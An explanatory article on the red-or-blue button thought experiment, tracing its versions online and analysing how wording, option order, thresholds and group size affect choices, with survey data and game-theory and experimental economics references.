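# How wording, option order and collective or individual framing change what people choose together

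## The two-button question and its equivalent wordings

The two-button question is a thought experiment in which many people choose privately and simultaneously, and their combined choices decide who lives. Tim Urban, creator of the blog Wait But Why, posted the best-known version as a poll on X on 24 April 2026. Everyone in the world has to press either a red or a blue button. "If more than 50% of people press the blue button, everyone survives", Urban wrote. If less than half do, "only people who pressed the red button survive". Three days later the post had more than 22.5 million views, according to Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question*, and people were arguing over the answer, with each side finding its own choice obvious.

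That disagreement is partly about morals and partly about how the question is described. Rewording the question can move some readers toward the other button even when every combination of choices still gives each person the same outcome as before. Two descriptions that give the same outcomes are equivalent wordings, and a difference in people's choices between them is a framing effect. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, trace the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed around 1980 that rewording a choice can reverse people's preferences.

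### Where the question came from

The oldest version that Know Your Meme has found predates Urban's and appeared on r/polls, a Reddit forum, on 20 April 2023. A user called Deadshot37 described a red button and a blue button. If most people pressed red, everyone who pressed blue would die, and if most people pressed blue, nobody would die. About 4,000 people voted, but the post did not spread further.

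The question first spread widely as a choice between pills. On 13 August 2023 the X user lisatomic5 posted a poll, credited to a 12-year-old, in which everyone who answers takes a blue or a red pill. If more than half choose blue, everyone lives; "if not, red pills live and blue pills die". The poll received 68,774 votes, and people soon began to rewrite it. An X user called Roko replaced the blue pill with a walk into a human blender. A post in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023), a thread on the forum The Motte, quotes Roko's version as proof that choosing blue is stupid.

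Urban replaced the pills with buttons and also widened the group taking part. The 2023 poll covers only its own respondents, who can at least read a post on X, while Urban's version covers everyone in the world. According to Pirate Wires (2026), he clarified that even toddlers take part, each in a private room and without help. The rule is the same, but Urban's readers have to account for many more people pressing blue by accident. The pill poll also names blue first, while Urban names red first, and its "if not" covers a tie, which Urban's "less than 50%" does not.

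### The table of outcomes

The philosopher Kreuder (2026), in *Pressing the Button*, presents the choice as a grid with the chooser's button down the side and the result of the vote across the top. The grid below is a slightly expanded version.

| | More than half press blue | Less than half press blue |
|---|---|---|
| You press red | You live, and so does everyone else | You live; everyone who pressed blue dies |
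| You press blue | You live, and so does everyone else | You die, with everyone else who pressed blue |

The chooser dies in only one of the four cells, which is in the blue row. The two buttons can be compared by holding everyone else's choice fixed. In a group of 101 people, the chooser faces 100 others. If 49 or fewer of them press blue, a chooser who also presses blue dies, because the blue total is at most 50, short of a majority. If 50 or more of them press blue, the chooser survives with either button. Red is therefore never worse for the chooser's survival and is sometimes better, a relation game theorists call weak dominance. This makes red the safe option and blue the threshold option, since blue is safe only if enough others press it too.

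Pirate Wires calls red "the dominant strategy" without the qualifier. The qualifier matters because under a blue majority the two buttons do equally well for the person pressing. The argument also covers only the chooser's own survival. If exactly 50 of the 100 others press blue, the chooser's vote decides whether those 50 people live. Pressing blue makes 51 and saves everyone, while pressing red leaves the 50 to die, and the chooser survives either way. In that one case, anyone who gives those lives any weight has a reason to press blue. Kreuder thinks the case is too unlikely to plan around when more than 8 billion people are voting, though he grants that the number of lives at stake may make up for the low odds.

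Only blue pressers can die, and they die only when they are a minority. So nobody dies if everyone presses red or if more than half press blue. Otherwise, everyone who pressed blue dies. In a group of 101, deaths peak at fifty, when fifty people press blue, and fall to zero if one more person does.

### Equilibria and focal points

In *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, Osborne (2002) defines an equilibrium as a pattern of choices in which no player can do better by choosing differently while all the others keep their choices. If people care only about their own survival, the equilibria of the two-button question are exactly these two results in which nobody dies. Nobody can gain by switching when everyone survives, but anyone who dies pressed blue and would have lived by pressing red.

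The two-button question has one Nash equilibrium in which everyone presses red and a great many with blue majorities, one for each group of people who could form such a majority. *Them or us?* (Open Forum, 2026), by the games scholar Steven Conway, links the choice of red to "the Nash equilibrium", as though there were only one. The post in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* comes closer, listing all-red and all-blue as equilibria and adding that only all-red is "stable". More precisely, a person who switches alone dies if everyone else presses red but loses nothing if everyone else presses blue.

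The two-button question can be compared with the Stag Hunt, which Osborne takes from a sentence by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Each hunter can keep pursuing a stag or leave to catch a hare. The stag escapes unless all of them stay, but one hunter can catch a hare alone. As in the button question, one option is safe and the other depends on what others do, and both all-stag and all-hare are equilibria. But each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so the hunters who take the risk are better off if the hunt succeeds. In the button question, a blue presser gains nothing from a blue majority that pressing red would not have given. The majority saves only blue pressers, so a voter who joins it can help only the others who did the same.

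People who know the equilibria still have to choose which one to aim for. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people who cannot talk to each other often converge on an option because it stands out to all of them. Such an option is called a focal point. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if they could not arrange it beforehand, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked as well if both people went there. In the two-button question, all-red can stand out because it is safe for each person, and blue can stand out because it needs only a majority. The wording of the options may affect which one stands out.

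### Four wordings of one rule

The following four versions, cut down to their rules, show how far a description can move while the outcomes stay where they are.

| Version | Rules | Safe option | Threshold option | At exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If less than half do, only those who pressed red survive. | Red | Blue | No rule |
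| Individual | If you press red, you live. If you press blue, you live only if more than half press blue. | Red | Blue | Blue pressers die |
| Blender | If you do nothing, you live. If you walk into the blender, you die unless at least half of all people walk in, which overloads it. | Staying out | Walking in | Those inside live |
| Labelled buttons | Pressing KILL gives you a sticker and adds one to a counter. Pressing PEACE does nothing. If the counter reaches half the number of people, a mad scientist murders everyone without a sticker. | KILL | PEACE | PEACE pressers die |

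Urban's collective version describes what happens if a majority presses blue, then what happens otherwise. The individual version describes the same outcomes by button, first for a person who presses red and then for a person who presses blue. Pirate Wires prints an individual version in which nothing happens to red pressers and a blue presser dies "UNLESS more than half also click the blue button".

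The collective and individual versions each follow from the other. The collective version implies the individual one because "everyone survives" includes the reader, and "only those who pressed red" includes the reader only if the reader pressed red. Applying the individual rule to every voter gives the collective version, since everyone lives if there is a blue majority and only the red pressers live if there is a blue minority. This second derivation assumes that all the other voters face the same rule as "you", which the individual version can easily leave unstated.

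Roko's blender also matches the table row by row. Staying out is the safe row, and walking in is the other, where people die if too few follow and survive if the machine overloads. *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* contains a gentler version. A plane has come down in the sea, every passenger has a life vest, and someone proposes that more than half of them turn their vests into a raft. The raft would save everyone without a vest, but the only passengers without one would be those who gave theirs up to build it.

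The KILL and PEACE buttons come from an online discussion of the pill poll and have the same outcomes as Urban's red and blue buttons, respectively. If KILL falls short of half, the mad scientist leaves everybody alone, as under a blue majority. If KILL reaches half, the people with stickers live and the rest die, as when blue fails. In the forum thread that quotes the blender, a commenter defending blue reversed the blender story in a similar way, so that nobody dies unless more than half of all people step onto a "blend everybody else" button. Both sides can therefore find a story with the same outcomes that makes the opposing choice look irrational or murderous.

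### Where the equivalence is loose

The last column of the table shows the clearest mismatch. Wang and Zhang formally check that their individual and collective texts match, and the check counts a vote of exactly 50% as a success for the threshold option. However, their collective text covers only cases where more than half vote for one side or the other, and has no rule for a tie.

Among billions of voters, an exact tie is so unlikely that it hardly matters whether a tie counts as success, and with an odd number of voters a tie cannot occur. In a small group, the tie rule can change the whole problem. If there are two voters and a tie kills the blue presser, pressing blue is safe only if the other person presses it too. If a tie counts as success, one blue vote is already half, so pressing blue carries no risk for either of them and the dilemma disappears.

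Other mismatches come from the story around the rule. Urban makes everyone press a button, so a toddler who understands nothing may well press blue. In the blender version, doing nothing is the safe option, so a toddler is safe unless they wander in. A reader may also wonder whether the blades are already turning when the first person steps inside, or whether a crowd would really stop the motor, while a button raises no such doubts. None of this is in the rules, but a reader who pictures it weighs somewhat different risks and expects somewhat different behaviour from other people.

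The KILL counter goes up with every press, so the version matches Urban's only if each person presses once. The same writer also devised a companion problem with a button marked DEATH, but at first reversed the threshold, so that the button killed those who pressed it only if more than half of people had done so. A reader pointed out the mistake.

Some variants look like rewordings but change the outcomes. In one, from the same thread as the blender, each person picks a pill for a random stranger, and another stranger picks theirs. Each person's choice then affects their own survival only through the majority, so the table of outcomes no longer applies.

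### Wording, order and scope

Versions that share the table vary in three features, and people who compare them often change several at once. The most visible feature is wording in the narrow sense, meaning the names of the options and the story around them. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults, changed only the button colors. Half of the respondents got Urban's text almost word for word, and the other half got the same text, with the clauses in the same order, but with purple in place of red and yellow in place of blue.

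Order is the sequence in which the options and the rules appear, and an order effect is a change in answers caused by position alone. The options and the rules can follow different orders in the same text. Urban named the red button before the blue one, but gave the rule for a blue majority before the rule for a blue minority. Deadshot37 also named red first, but began the rules with a red majority.

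Outcome scope is whether the text states what happens to the individual chooser or to the whole group. "You will survive if..." is an individual wording, and "everyone will survive if..." is a collective one. Wang and Zhang vary almost nothing but scope. Both of their texts call the options A and B and present the safe option first. However, the texts also differ in whether they state the good outcome of B. The individual text says that choosing B can lead to death, but not that people who choose B survive if they are the majority. The collective text says that "everyone will survive" if a majority chooses B.

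The rewording in Pirate Wires departs further from Urban's original. It describes outcomes for the individual instead of the group, and it puts the guarantee for red pressers first, where Urban put the blue majority. If people answered the two texts differently, that alone wouldn't show whether the change in scope or the change in order was responsible. An individual wording that kept Urban's order would begin with blue: if you press blue, you survive provided that more than half press blue, and otherwise you die; if you press red, you survive.

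## What people answer in surveys and online polls

In most published polls of the two-button question, a majority chose blue. The most informative is the YouGov survey of 1 to 5 May 2026, because YouGov randomly assigned respondents to see either red and blue buttons or purple and yellow ones. YouGov drew the respondents from an opt-in panel and weighted their answers to match the country's adult citizens on age, education, past votes and several other characteristics.

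| | Red and blue (562 people) | Purple and yellow (550 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold option | Blue, 64% | Yellow, 62% |
| Safe option | Red, 19% | Purple, 24% |
| Not sure | 17% | 14% |

Urban's poll on X offered only the two buttons, so a fair comparison excludes people who were unsure. Among those who picked a button, 77% picked blue in the first half and 72% picked yellow in the second.

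The change of colours tested whether blue had succeeded because Americans associate it with the Democrats and red with the Republicans. This explanation was popular as soon as the pill poll spread in 2023. According to *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023*, one of the top replies to the poll associated red with "intolerance and fascism". A commenter in that thread bet that 99% of the result came from people confusing the pills with the parties, and expected progressives to show the effect most. With the new colours, the majority fell by two points overall and from 75% to 73% among Democrats, much less than that theory would predict.

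A small effect of colour is still possible. The survey's weights run from about 0.05 to 6.5, so some answers count for much more than others, which makes the sample less precise. The usual approximation divides the sample size by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, here 1 + 0.89², or about 1.8. Each half of the survey is then about as precise as a simple random sample of a little over 300 people. The two-point gap between blue and yellow has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 6 points in yellow's favour to about 10 in blue's.

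### Party and education

Republicans chose blue 49% of the time (155 respondents) and yellow 63% of the time (164 respondents). This 14-point gap is in the direction the party theory predicts if some Republicans avoided blue because it is the Democratic color, but it falls just short of the conventional threshold of about two standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce. With the design effect of 1.8, it is about 7.4 points, and the gap is 1.9 times as large. If every respondent counted equally, the standard error would be about 5.5 points and the ratio would be 2.5.

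The rest of the table makes the party theory look weaker. Republicans chose the safe option at similar rates in both halves, 32% for red and 29% for purple. Most of the 14-point gap among Republicans came from those who were not sure, who made up 18% in the red-and-blue half and 8% in the other. Independents differed by 14 points in the opposite direction, with 66% choosing blue and 52% choosing yellow. That gap is 2.1 standard errors after weighting, larger than the Republican one, and loyalty to a party's colour does not explain it.

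YouGov published figures for 20 groups in both halves of the survey. With 20 comparisons, about one group should differ between the halves by more than two standard errors by chance alone, and only the independents did. The difference among Republicans may be noise, though someone who looked only at that group could easily have come up with a convincing explanation for it.

In the red-and-blue half, college graduates pressed blue more often than people without a degree (74% against 58%), but only because fewer of them were not sure (7% against 23%). In both groups, 19% chose red, the safe option. In the purple-and-yellow half, 12% of graduates and 15% of people without a degree were not sure, and 24% of each group chose purple, the safe option.

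The survey began a week after Urban's post, so many graduates may have already seen the red-and-blue question online and made up their minds. That would explain why they hesitated more over purple and yellow, but not why people without a degree hesitated less over those colours. The difference between the two education gaps is 13 points, or about 2.3 standard errors after weighting, and it too is one of many possible comparisons in the tables.

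### What the survey kept the same

Both halves kept Urban's collective wording and his order, with the safe option named first. The survey therefore provides considerable evidence about the effect of colour, but none about the effect of outcome scope or the order of the options and clauses. The published tables also do not show the order in which the answers appeared on respondents' screens, which can affect survey results.

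The untested features may well matter more than colour. In an online discussion of the pill poll, one person admitted that they wanted the blue pill but would refuse to enter the blender. They had been thinking of the poll as a contest between two results, of which blue's was better, and had not quite registered that red guaranteed their own survival. An individual wording makes this guarantee hard to miss.

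A reader of another online analysis suggested testing this without a blender. The suggested version keeps the red and blue buttons, gives the rule in the individual wording and adds that everyone has received the same instructions. Most individual wordings leave out that last statement. The reader expected the red vote to rise significantly.

No published survey of the two-button question appears to have randomly assigned people to an individual or a collective wording. Such a survey would be simple to run. With a sample of YouGov's size and weighting split in two, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point shift, so it would probably detect the large change that many people expect but could easily miss a small one. Separating the effect of individual or collective wording from that of option order would require four versions and about twice as many respondents.

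### Polls on social media

The online polls are much larger, and their results are much further apart.

| Poll | Votes | Share for blue |
|---|---|---|
| Deadshot37 on r/polls, April 2023 | About 3,700 | 70% |
| lisatomic5 on X, August 2023 | 68,774 | 64.9% |
| rdrama.net, August 2023 | Not reported | 10% |
| Tim Urban on X, April 2026 | Over 95,500 | 57.9% |
| Aella on X, with an 80% threshold | Not reported | 66.5% |

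The figures for Deadshot37, lisatomic5 and Urban come from Know Your Meme. The Reddit percentage leaves out roughly 300 people who clicked only to see the results.

The three polls with the usual threshold and a blue majority differ in too many ways to isolate an effect of wording. Deadshot37 and lisatomic5 both wrote that blue choosers would "die", while Urban wrote only that red pressers would survive, and his poll has the lowest blue share of the three. This fits a commenter's suggestion in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* that the word "die" makes people avoid red. But Urban also included toddlers, which gives people an extra reason to press blue, and the polls ran on different sites or in different years, before different audiences. Any of these differences could account for a few points.

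The same question can produce opposite majorities in different audiences. Almost 65% of voters on X chose blue in the pill question, but when members of rdrama.net, a forum whose users like to provoke, voted on it, 90% chose red and 10% chose blue. The person who reported the rdrama.net vote on The Motte thought that even some of the blue voters had chosen it just to be dramatic.

Aella, an X personality known for her polls, raised the threshold to 80%, which makes blue voters much harder to save, as the next section explains. Yet 66.5% of her voters chose blue, a higher share than in Urban's poll, and all of them would have died had the poll been real. It is far more plausible that her followers differ from his than that people like blue better when it is more likely to kill them.

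The YouTuber MrBeast posted a similar question four days after Urban and drew 10 million views, according to the summary of TBPN's podcast episode *Tech Earnings Quadkill, Red Button vs Blue Button* (2026). Pirate Wires describes his results as "nearly identical" to Urban's but gives no percentage. The podcast's summary also mentions a large, nationally representative American survey by David Shor, without giving figures. A student newspaper polled its own school for Voices of Winchester's *Red vs Blue Button Brought to WT* and found 50.5% for blue.

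Some polls have also reportedly produced red majorities. In *Red button or blue button dilemma*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, the first poster had heard from a content creator that as many as 60% chose red in some polls. The thread's version of the dilemma covers everyone in one country and states outright that blue pressers die if red wins. The report is second-hand and gives no vote counts, so it is weak evidence about that wording.

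Roko Mijic, who wrote the blender version, polled his followers on it and later concluded that wording influences people more than the game's logic does, but he gave no figures. Even a large red majority in his poll would be hard to interpret, because he had been arguing publicly for red and his followers are a different group from the people who answered lisatomic5's poll.

All of these polls have self-selected samples. A person votes in an X poll only if the post reaches them and they care enough to click, and people on each side then share the post with others who tend to agree with them. More votes do not correct this bias. Urban's result would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points if his voters were a random sample, but no one can say which population they represent. YouGov's panel members also volunteered, but they signed up for surveys in general rather than for this question,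 and weighting corrects at least for the characteristics that the company measured.

### Answers that cost nothing

People who answer blue in a poll risk nothing, and many red pressers think this fully explains blue's majority. *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* quotes one of them, who attributed the pill result to "preference falsification", which means reporting a preference other than one's real one. This person wrote that if the danger were "salient and believable, red would win", and called the blue vote "cost-free signaling".

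People who vote blue may be signalling their generosity to others or to themselves. Open Forum lists the fear of being judged for picking red among the reasons that blue pressers might give, and the version of the question printed there ends with "BE HONEST". But X does not show who voted for what, so other people learn how someone voted only if the voter tells them. YouGov's respondents answered a web form with no audience of followers, and blue did better among them than in Urban's poll. Showing off in public is therefore unlikely to explain most of the blue vote. Wanting to think well of oneself could still explain a lot of it, because that motive doesn't require an audience.

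If everyone who was not sure in the red-and-blue half of the survey had pressed red, blue would still have had 64%. More than a fifth of blue's supporters would then have had to switch for it to lose its majority. In Urban's poll, about one in seven would have been enough. These shares are not large, given that people who stayed with blue might die.

The switching could also lead to more switching. Some people press blue because they expect it to win anyway. If they come to believe that real danger will frighten others into pressing red, blue will seem less safe, and they will have a reason to switch even if they were not frightened at first. Pirate Wires gives this kind of reason for doubting that a worldwide majority would choose blue under an actual threat of death.

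Real stakes would also make the deaths of other people real, which pushes people towards blue. A commenter on The Motte at first thought red was obviously right. Then he remembered that his sister believes her husband is colour-blind. She might take the blue pill in case her husband took it by mistake, he might take it because he knew she would, and their mother would certainly take it to save her daughter. After thinking this through, the commenter settled on blue. People answering a poll on X can treat the other voters as a percentage, but in a real vote they would be thinking about their children and parents.

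Defenders of blue also point to how people behave in emergencies. Soldiers hold a position when running would be safer for each of them, and people go into the water to save drowning strangers, so fear of death does not reliably make people selfish. Another commenter in the same thread said that the military people in the discussion seemed to understand blue best, and argued that groups do better when their members take risks for one another.

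In most emergencies, such as a drowning, the victim is in danger before the rescuer arrives, whereas nobody in the button question is in danger until they press blue. Rescuers can also usually see what others are doing, and an army can punish deserters, but voters in the button question choose alone and in secret.

A closer comparison from the thread is a village facing an enemy army that will kill anyone who resists and leave everyone else unharmed. If enough villagers take up arms, the enemy calls off the attack. The commenter who proposed it thought joining makes sense if some neighbours will fight whatever the odds, you care enough about them to risk your life, and the defence is likely to reach the size it needs. Many people have joined such defences, and many others have stayed at home. Whether people facing the button would act more like those who joined or those who stayed at home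 depends largely on what they expect others to do, which a hypothetical poll does not measure.

People therefore disagree about which button most voters would press in a real vote. A reader commenting on *Red vs Blue*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that more than 70% would press blue, because few people would reason like game theorists and most cultures are more communal than Western ones. Neither this guess nor the opposite one is based on data from a vote with lives at stake, and no experiment could ethically collect such data.

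Aella came closest to a test with consequences. Pirate Wires reports that she picked 10% of the users of Glosso, her small social media site, at random and made them choose red or blue. If fewer than half chose blue, she would permanently ban the accounts that had chosen it. The result was the same as in the hypothetical polls. This is some evidence against the idea that support for blue collapses as soon as choosing it carries any real risk, but the users came from one unusual community, and losing an account on a small website is much less serious than dying.

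## Which choice is simpler for each person and which is simpler for the group

People on both sides of the argument call their own button the simple choice, but they mean different things by it. Red is simpler for the person who presses it, because that person lives whatever anyone else does, while someone who presses blue lives only if a majority does the same. For a group that wants nobody to die, blue is simpler. In a group of 1,000, any 501 people can save everyone by pressing blue, whereas red saves everyone only if all 1,000 press it. "Simple" can also mean that a choice takes few words to describe, which depends on who wrote the question.

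Red is not simple for people who also care whether the others live, because whichever button they press, they have to wonder what the majority will do.

### Deaths at each level of blue support

Let b be the share of the group that presses blue and D(b) the share that dies. If a tie counts as a failure for blue, then:

D(b) = b when b ≤ 1/2

D(b) = 0 when b > 1/2

The function rises steadily up to the threshold and drops suddenly just after it.

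Suppose that 1,000 people all aim for the same button and 2% of them press the other one by mistake. If they are aiming for red, anyone who presses blue by mistake dies, so 20 people die. If they are aiming for blue, 20 people press red, the other 980 press blue, and nobody dies. Everyone would survive even if 499 people pressed red by mistake.

An error rate of 2% is plausible. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, offered 174 people in Frankfurt and Barcelona a choice between €15 for certain and a two-thirds chance of €15. At least 11 (6%) took the gamble, which could leave them worse off but never better off. People might concentrate harder if their lives were at stake, but they would also be frightened, and Urban's version includes toddlers, who may not understand the choice.

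But if blue falls just short, at 49%, 490 of the 1,000 people die, compared with 20 under the red plan. Defenders of red expect this kind of failure because people will probably be more likely to abandon a plan that requires them to risk their lives than one that lets them save themselves. If 490 people die whenever the blue plan fails and 20 always die under the red plan, the blue plan has to succeed about 96% of the time to do as well on average.

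The plans also differ in who dies when they fail. Under the red plan, the people who die are those who didn't follow it, which is why some red pressers feel little responsibility for them. When a blue plan fails, only the people who followed it die.

Both sides can find support in the same graph. In the earlier group of 101, pressing blue adds one death, the chooser's own, in 50 cases and prevents 50 deaths in one case, so the total deaths added and prevented are equal. This is true for any threshold and any size of group, because each blue press below the threshold adds one death, and the press that crosses it prevents all of those deaths. Which button saves more lives on average therefore depends on how likely each case is, and so on what the chooser believes about the others.

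### The effect of the threshold

The threshold could also be something other than a majority. The table below varies the share that blue has to exceed, while keeping the 1,000 people and the 20 mistakes the same.

| Blue must exceed | Blue presses needed | Most people who can die | Deaths if all aim for red and 20 err | Deaths if all aim for blue and 20 err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
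| 50% | 501 | 500 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 801 | 800 | 20 | 0 |
| 99% | 991 | 990 | 20 | 980 |

At a 1% threshold, the 20 people who press blue by mistake are enough to save one another. At 99%, the blue plan can absorb only nine mistakes, so if 20 people press red by mistake, everyone who pressed blue dies. The blue plan still needs fewer people to comply than the red plan, 991 rather than 1,000, but hardly anyone would call it safer. The number of people who must comply is a poor guide unless one also considers what happens when slightly too few do.

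The 80% row looks reassuring because it assumes that nearly everyone is trying to press blue. With a vote like Urban's, about 58% for blue, everyone survives at the usual threshold, but 580 people in every 1,000 die at this one.

Heinemann and colleagues tested how people respond to a change of threshold when money is at stake. Participants made sets of ten choices between a sure amount, which rose from €1.50 to €15 in equal steps, and a risky option that paid €15 or nothing. In three of the sets, the risky option paid only if enough members of the participant's group also chose it. Such games are closely related to threshold public goods games, in which a group gets a shared benefit only if enough of its members contribute. Wang and Zhang classify their version of the two-button question as a threshold public goods game.

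Participants took fewer risks as the threshold rose. In groups of four in Frankfurt, they chose the risky option in 6.2 of the ten rows on average when it needed a third of the other members to choose it too, and in 4.4 when it needed two thirds. But their choices, combined with their attitudes to an ordinary gamble, imply that most of them underestimated the chance of success at the lower threshold and overestimated it at the higher one. If people misjudge the button question in the same way, they will be too optimistic about blue at high thresholds, which could help explain the blue majority in Aella's 80% poll.

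The last row of each set, where the sure amount was also €15, has the same structure as the two-button question. The sure option guarantees €15, and the risky option can at best match it, though choosing it may help others who also choose it. Of the 131 people in Frankfurt who answered consistently, 13 still chose the risky option when it needed a third of the others to choose it too, and four did when it needed two thirds. Six of the 13 had also taken the two-thirds gamble over a certain €15, so they may have enjoyed gambling or misread the last row.

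These shares are far below the 64% who chose blue in YouGov's survey. But the students were playing for money, in small groups without toddlers, and their instructions addressed each person individually ("you receive 15 Euros"). Any of these differences could explain the gap. Still, a guarantee stated this plainly didn't produce unanimity. If ten people chose as these 131 did when the risky option needed a third of the others to choose it too, all ten would take the sure money about 35% of the time.

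### The effect of group size

With two players, a majority means both of them, so blue loses its advantage for the group. If both players aim for the same button and each has a 2% chance of pressing the wrong one, somebody dies 3.9% of the time whether the plan is red or blue. The person who dies is the one who made the mistake if the plan was red, and the other player if it was blue.

With a third player, the two plans are no longer equally risky. The blue plan now works if two of the three choose blue, while the red plan still needs all three to choose red. At the same error rate, somebody dies 5.8% of the time if all three aim for red and 0.12% of the time if all three aim for blue.

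The larger the group, the less likely it is that everyone will choose red. If ten people all aim for red and each has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance that all of them choose it is 82%. For 100 people the chance is 13%, and for 1,000 it is about two in a billion. For 8 billion people to have an even chance of all choosing red, each person's error rate would have to be below one in 11 billion.

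A larger group, however, helps blue only if each person is more likely than not to press it. If each person independently has a 58% chance of pressing blue, blue wins 62% of the time among three people, about 95% of the time among 101 and practically always among 1,000. If the chance is 42%, blue loses just as reliably. Luck can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group the result follows the general leaning of the population.

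The participants in Frankfurt seem to have missed how group size affected the risky option's chance of success. When the option needed a fixed share of the other members to choose it, group size had no significant effect on their choices. Yet when the sure amount was €6 and the risky option needed two thirds of the others, Heinemann and colleagues calculated that it would succeed 66% of the time in groups of four and 22% in groups of ten. On average, too few people chose the option to reach its threshold, and larger groups were less likely to reach it by chance.

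### Trust and the people who press blue anyway

The usual argument for red as a group plan is that it needs no trust. Self-interest is reason enough to follow it, so nobody has to make a promise, guess the result or rely on a stranger's courage. Red pressers add that there is nothing to gain from blue, because everyone is alive before the vote and the best a blue majority can do is keep them alive. In an online discussion of an earlier version, one person compared blue to an investment in which everyone who pays in $10,000 gets exactly $10,000 back if enough others join and loses it all if they don't, so the obvious choice is to keep the money.

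Defenders of blue answer that some people will press blue anyway. Kreuder considers this virtually certain. On a planet with 8 billion inhabitants, 400 million people would die if 95% pressed red. A participant in the same discussion doubted that red could reach even that share without coordination beforehand, because many voters are young children, have trouble telling colours apart or make mistakes under stress.

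Red pressers reply that parents would tell their children which button to press, as they teach them to stay out of traffic. That may work for many versions of the question, but not for Urban's, in which toddlers choose alone. Red pressers also reply that a blue majority might be no more achievable than universal red. If neither is achievable, each person who switches to red reduces the death toll by one, and it seems unfair to accuse them of choosing those deaths.

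The two sides sometimes illustrate their disagreement with a monster that lives on a mountain and eats anyone who walks into its mouth, unless enough people walk in at once. A red presser thinks it is absurd to march up the mountain to save the other marchers. A blue presser points out that small children, tourists and people looking for lost pets wander up there every year. The red presser suggests warning signs and rescue parties. These would probably be the best solution in a real village, but there is no time for them in the two-button question.

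A person who only wants to stay alive can choose red without trusting anyone else. If the aim is for nobody to die, red requires more trust than blue, because everyone has to choose it, while blue needs only a majority. In a worldwide vote, universal red almost certainly won't happen, but that alone doesn't make a blue majority likely. In a room of ten attentive adults, universal red is quite realistic, which largely removes the strongest argument for blue.

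### What each wording leaves the reader to work out

The individual and collective versions in the earlier table of four wordings are both 19 words long, so neither is simpler overall. They differ in which option gets the shorter sentence. In the individual version, the rule for red takes six words ("If you press red, you live") and the rule for blue takes 13. In the collective version, the rule for a blue majority takes eight words ("If more than half press blue, everyone survives") and the rule for a blue minority takes 11.

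Each short sentence describes an outcome that has no exceptions. "You live" applies to anyone who presses red, whatever the others do, and "everyone survives" applies to all voters if a majority presses blue, whichever button they pressed. The longer sentences describe cases where someone's survival depends on a further condition.

Since the two versions imply each other, a reader of either can work out what the other makes obvious. To find red's guarantee in the collective wording, for example, a reader has to check what happens with a blue majority and with a blue minority. This is easy, but a reader who already has an answer in mind has little reason to do it.

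The person who wanted the blue pill but refused to enter the blender had compared only the results of a blue win and a red win. A blue win is better, but that would settle the choice only if one person could decide which colour won. Each voter controls only their own button, and in nearly every case the same colour wins whichever one they press. Their choice does determine whether they are among the people at risk, which the collective wording leaves implicit.

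The individual wording can lead readers to the opposite error. A reader may notice that red is safe and blue is not, choose red, and never consider that a blue majority would also protect everyone who pressed blue by mistake. Red may still be the right choice, but the reader has made it without thinking about what happens to anyone else.

A question can state that nobody who presses red dies, and that nobody at all dies if more than half press blue, but that otherwise everyone who pressed blue dies. This version is slightly longer than the others and leaves less to infer, but it still has to mention one of the two guarantees first.

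### Experiments on complexity

Economists have studied whether people avoid complicated rules, though not with the two-button question. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) paid 275 people, mostly undergraduates, to follow 14 rules that told them which letter to type in response to letters on a screen. He then measured how much money they would give up to avoid following each rule again. One of the easiest rules was to type X until B appeared and type Y from then on.

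Oprea described each rule by its states (the distinct situations a person has to keep track of) and its transitions (the events that move the person between states). Each additional state raised the average cost of a rule by about $0.24, and each additional transition by about half as much. Rules cost less if they ended in a state that no later event could change. Red has something in common with those rules, since nothing other people do can affect whether someone who has pressed it survives.

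Oprea's closest comparison to equivalent wordings involved two rules that required the same letters in every situation. One description had two states, and the other had four, two of them redundant. Participants would give up $1.00 on average to avoid the two-state version and $1.79 to avoid the four-state version. The amounts would have been the same if participants had noticed the redundancy and reduced the longer description to its simpler equivalent. The number of words had no significant effect once Oprea accounted for the structure of the rules. This suggests that, in a wording of the button question, the number of conditions a reader has to keep in mind matters more than brevity.

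Oprea found that, among participants who made few mistakes, repeating a rule ten times lowered its cost by $0.48 but lowered the cost of the same rule with new letters by only $0.25. Someone who has thought carefully about buttons may therefore have to redo some of that thinking when the question is about pills or blenders.

The comparison is limited because typing letters according to a four-state rule takes effort, while pressing blue is no harder than pressing red. The effort in the button question goes into working out what each choice leads to. In a closer part of Oprea's experiment, some participants saw all the letters at once and had to work out the final answer in their heads. They would give up about $0.30 more per rule to avoid the task, so mental reasoning does seem to be a burden. But Oprea also distinguishes problems that need a lot of calculation from problems where the calculation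 is trivial and the intuitive approach is wrong. The blue-pill reader's mistake was of the second kind, since checking the two cases would have taken seconds.

Other experiments show that complexity can change what people choose as well as what they are willing to pay. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) asked people to learn from past results which option to pick. Most used procedures simpler than the best one and often earned less. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best procedure. Oprea also cites a 2014 experiment by Jones on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When Jones changed the game so that any cooperative strategy had more states to track, cooperation fell.

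In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is simple because a player can ignore what the other player does, and pressing red is simple for the same reason. However, the players in Jones's experiment had to remember earlier rounds, while button pressers choose only once. Jones's result makes it plausible that some people press red to avoid thinking about everyone else, but it doesn't show how many do.

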